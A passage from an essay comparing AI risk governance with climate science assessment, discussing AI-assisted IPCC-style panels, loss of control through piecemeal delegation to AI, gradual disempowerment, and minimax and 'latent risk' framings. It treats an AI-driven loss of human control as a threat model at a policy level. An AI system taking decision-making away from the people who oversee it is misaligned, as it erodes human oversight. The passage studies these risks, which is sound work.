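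| Superior truth machine | People direct the tools but trust the output more than they trust experts | Groups with an agenda publish rival "shadow" assessments from the same papers |
| Anticipatory resistance | People use AI for help but remain wary | Authors can't keep up with the literature, and limits on AI look unfair to poorer countries |
| Public backlash | AI does much of the work and the public turns against it | Any use of AI can discredit a report |

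AI might be excellent at summarising research and still damage the IPCC. Hundreds of researchers reach a shared view by arguing with one another, and governments then accept a text they helped to approve. A faster AI summary would skip both steps. Delegates from different countries might also get different answers, since American and Chinese AI systems may reflect where they come from.

AI translation could also help by bringing more researchers who aren't native English speakers into an assessment, which the IPCC has struggled to do by other means. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which such researchers needed 91 per cent more time to read a paper in English and 51 per cent more to write one.

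An assessment of AI has a further problem that climate assessment doesn't have, because its subject can help write it. AI already does some of this work. Kulveit and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT for parts of the writing and editing of their paper. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's check of METR's figures. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which language models play the part of experts and estimate probabilities for a risk model of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

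None of this proves bias, and a careful panel could look for it by putting the same question to models from several companies and to a group of people, then comparing the answers. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Climate scientists who distrust a program can compare its output with thermometer readings, but a panel that asked AI whether people were losing influence to AI would have no such readings to check the answer against, because influence is so hard to measure.

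*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the gradual loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them reasonable. A panel on AI risk would be making such decisions itself if it handed the search to AI, then the first draft, and then the weighing of evidence. A panel modeled on the climate one can still work then, but its authority would depend on keeping people responsible for the judgments, even where AI is quicker.

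### Writers who still find the comparison useful

Some people who know climate policy well think we can still learn a lot from the comparison despite these differences. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* prefers climate change to the nuclear bomb as a metaphor for AI, because many people acting in their own interest add to a danger that none of them intends. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that governments normally learn by analogy, but warns that rules based on individual harms overlook how AI reorganises decisions on a large scale.

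*Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, written by an energy and climate policy researcher and published in Resources, applies Weitzman's argument about catastrophe to AI. It argues that even a small chance of ruin can justify strong action, and that the main difference is that the worst risks from AI may arrive within years instead of decades. However, only part of Weitzman's argument carries over. He could estimate the chance of extreme warming because physicists had a formula for climate feedbacks and a measured range to put into it. On the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, the Resources researcher writes, "I don't know." That uncertainty may well be enough to justify caution, but not to determine how much.

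*Notes from the other existential risk* draws a more practical lesson from climate adaptation. For years climate campaigners avoided discussing how to live with warming because it sounded like giving up on preventing it, and many vulnerable places got help late as a result. The essay warns that AI safety researchers may neglect preparation in the same way. It also notes that restraint is harder to argue for with AI, because some people expect AI to cure cancer and nobody expected that of fossil fuels. But AI might be easier to control, because a handful of companies and a dozen or two states matter most in advanced AI, while climate change has billions of emitters.

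That last point holds for building AI, but much less for using it. The decisions that matter for structural risk are made by employers who replace staff, ministries that automate their offices and people who let a chatbot form their opinions. Like households that burn coal, they number in the many millions, and each one's choice makes little difference alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is similarly mixed on agreements between governments. It cites the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, as an encouraging precedent, but notes that countries then had a clear scientific consensus and alternative products. AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and gives competitors more immediate reasons not to cooperate.

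### Integrated catastrophe assessment

Kemp and colleagues want climate research to move closer to the study of structural risk. They argue that researchers have concentrated on warming of 1.5 to 2°C and on one harm at a time, partly because of the Paris targets and partly to avoid sounding alarmist. They propose an "integrated catastrophe assessment", which would study how extreme warming could set off other crises and lead to mass death or the collapse of societies. It would build on IAMs without relying on a single monetary figure. They call estimates of deaths a necessary moral measure that economics does not supply.

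The four regions that grow most of the world's exported maize illustrate this kind of chain of events. The yearly chance that these regions lose more than a tenth of their production is 7 per cent under 2°C of warming and 86 per cent under 4°C. A shortage raises food prices, some governments ban exports, prices rise further, and hungry countries that were already unstable may fall into conflict. An IAM with a smooth damage function includes the lost maize but leaves out the price rises, export bans and conflict.

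To study such chains, Kemp and colleagues would ask experts to map the causes and would then test the map with catastrophic scenarios that every group shares. They also suggest adapting models that economists built to understand the 2008 financial crisis, in which the failure of some banks brought down others. The results would be rough probabilities at best, which citizens' assemblies and similar bodies would discuss. Governments could rank policies by their worst outcomes, a rule known as minimax.

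Minimax avoids several of the obstacles that AI presents because it needs no price for lost influence and no probabilities, only a judgment about which outcome is worse. Suppose a country can automate its police or keep human officers. If the worst result of automation is a government that nobody can resist, and the worst result of keeping human officers is more crime, minimax favours keeping them. But it gives no answer when both choices could end in disaster. A country that refuses to automate its army may lose a war to one that has automated its own, so the likelihood of each outcome matters again.

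Kemp and colleagues have set out a research agenda, not a finished method. They admit that their thresholds for catastrophe, the death of a tenth or a quarter of the world's people, are partly arbitrary. Their map of extreme heat in unstable countries uses two scenarios, and van Vuuren and colleagues now call the emissions in one of them, SSP5-8.5, implausible.

Counting deaths would not work as a measure of gradual disempowerment, in which everyone may live comfortably. The term "latent risk", also from climate research, fits better. It means a risk that is dormant under some conditions and active under others, as when warming leaves the world less able to recover from a nuclear war. Similarly, a government that no longer needs its citizens may go on treating them well for decades. The danger would appear only in a crisis, when the government had to choose between its citizens' interests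 and its own and nothing obliged it to choose theirs.
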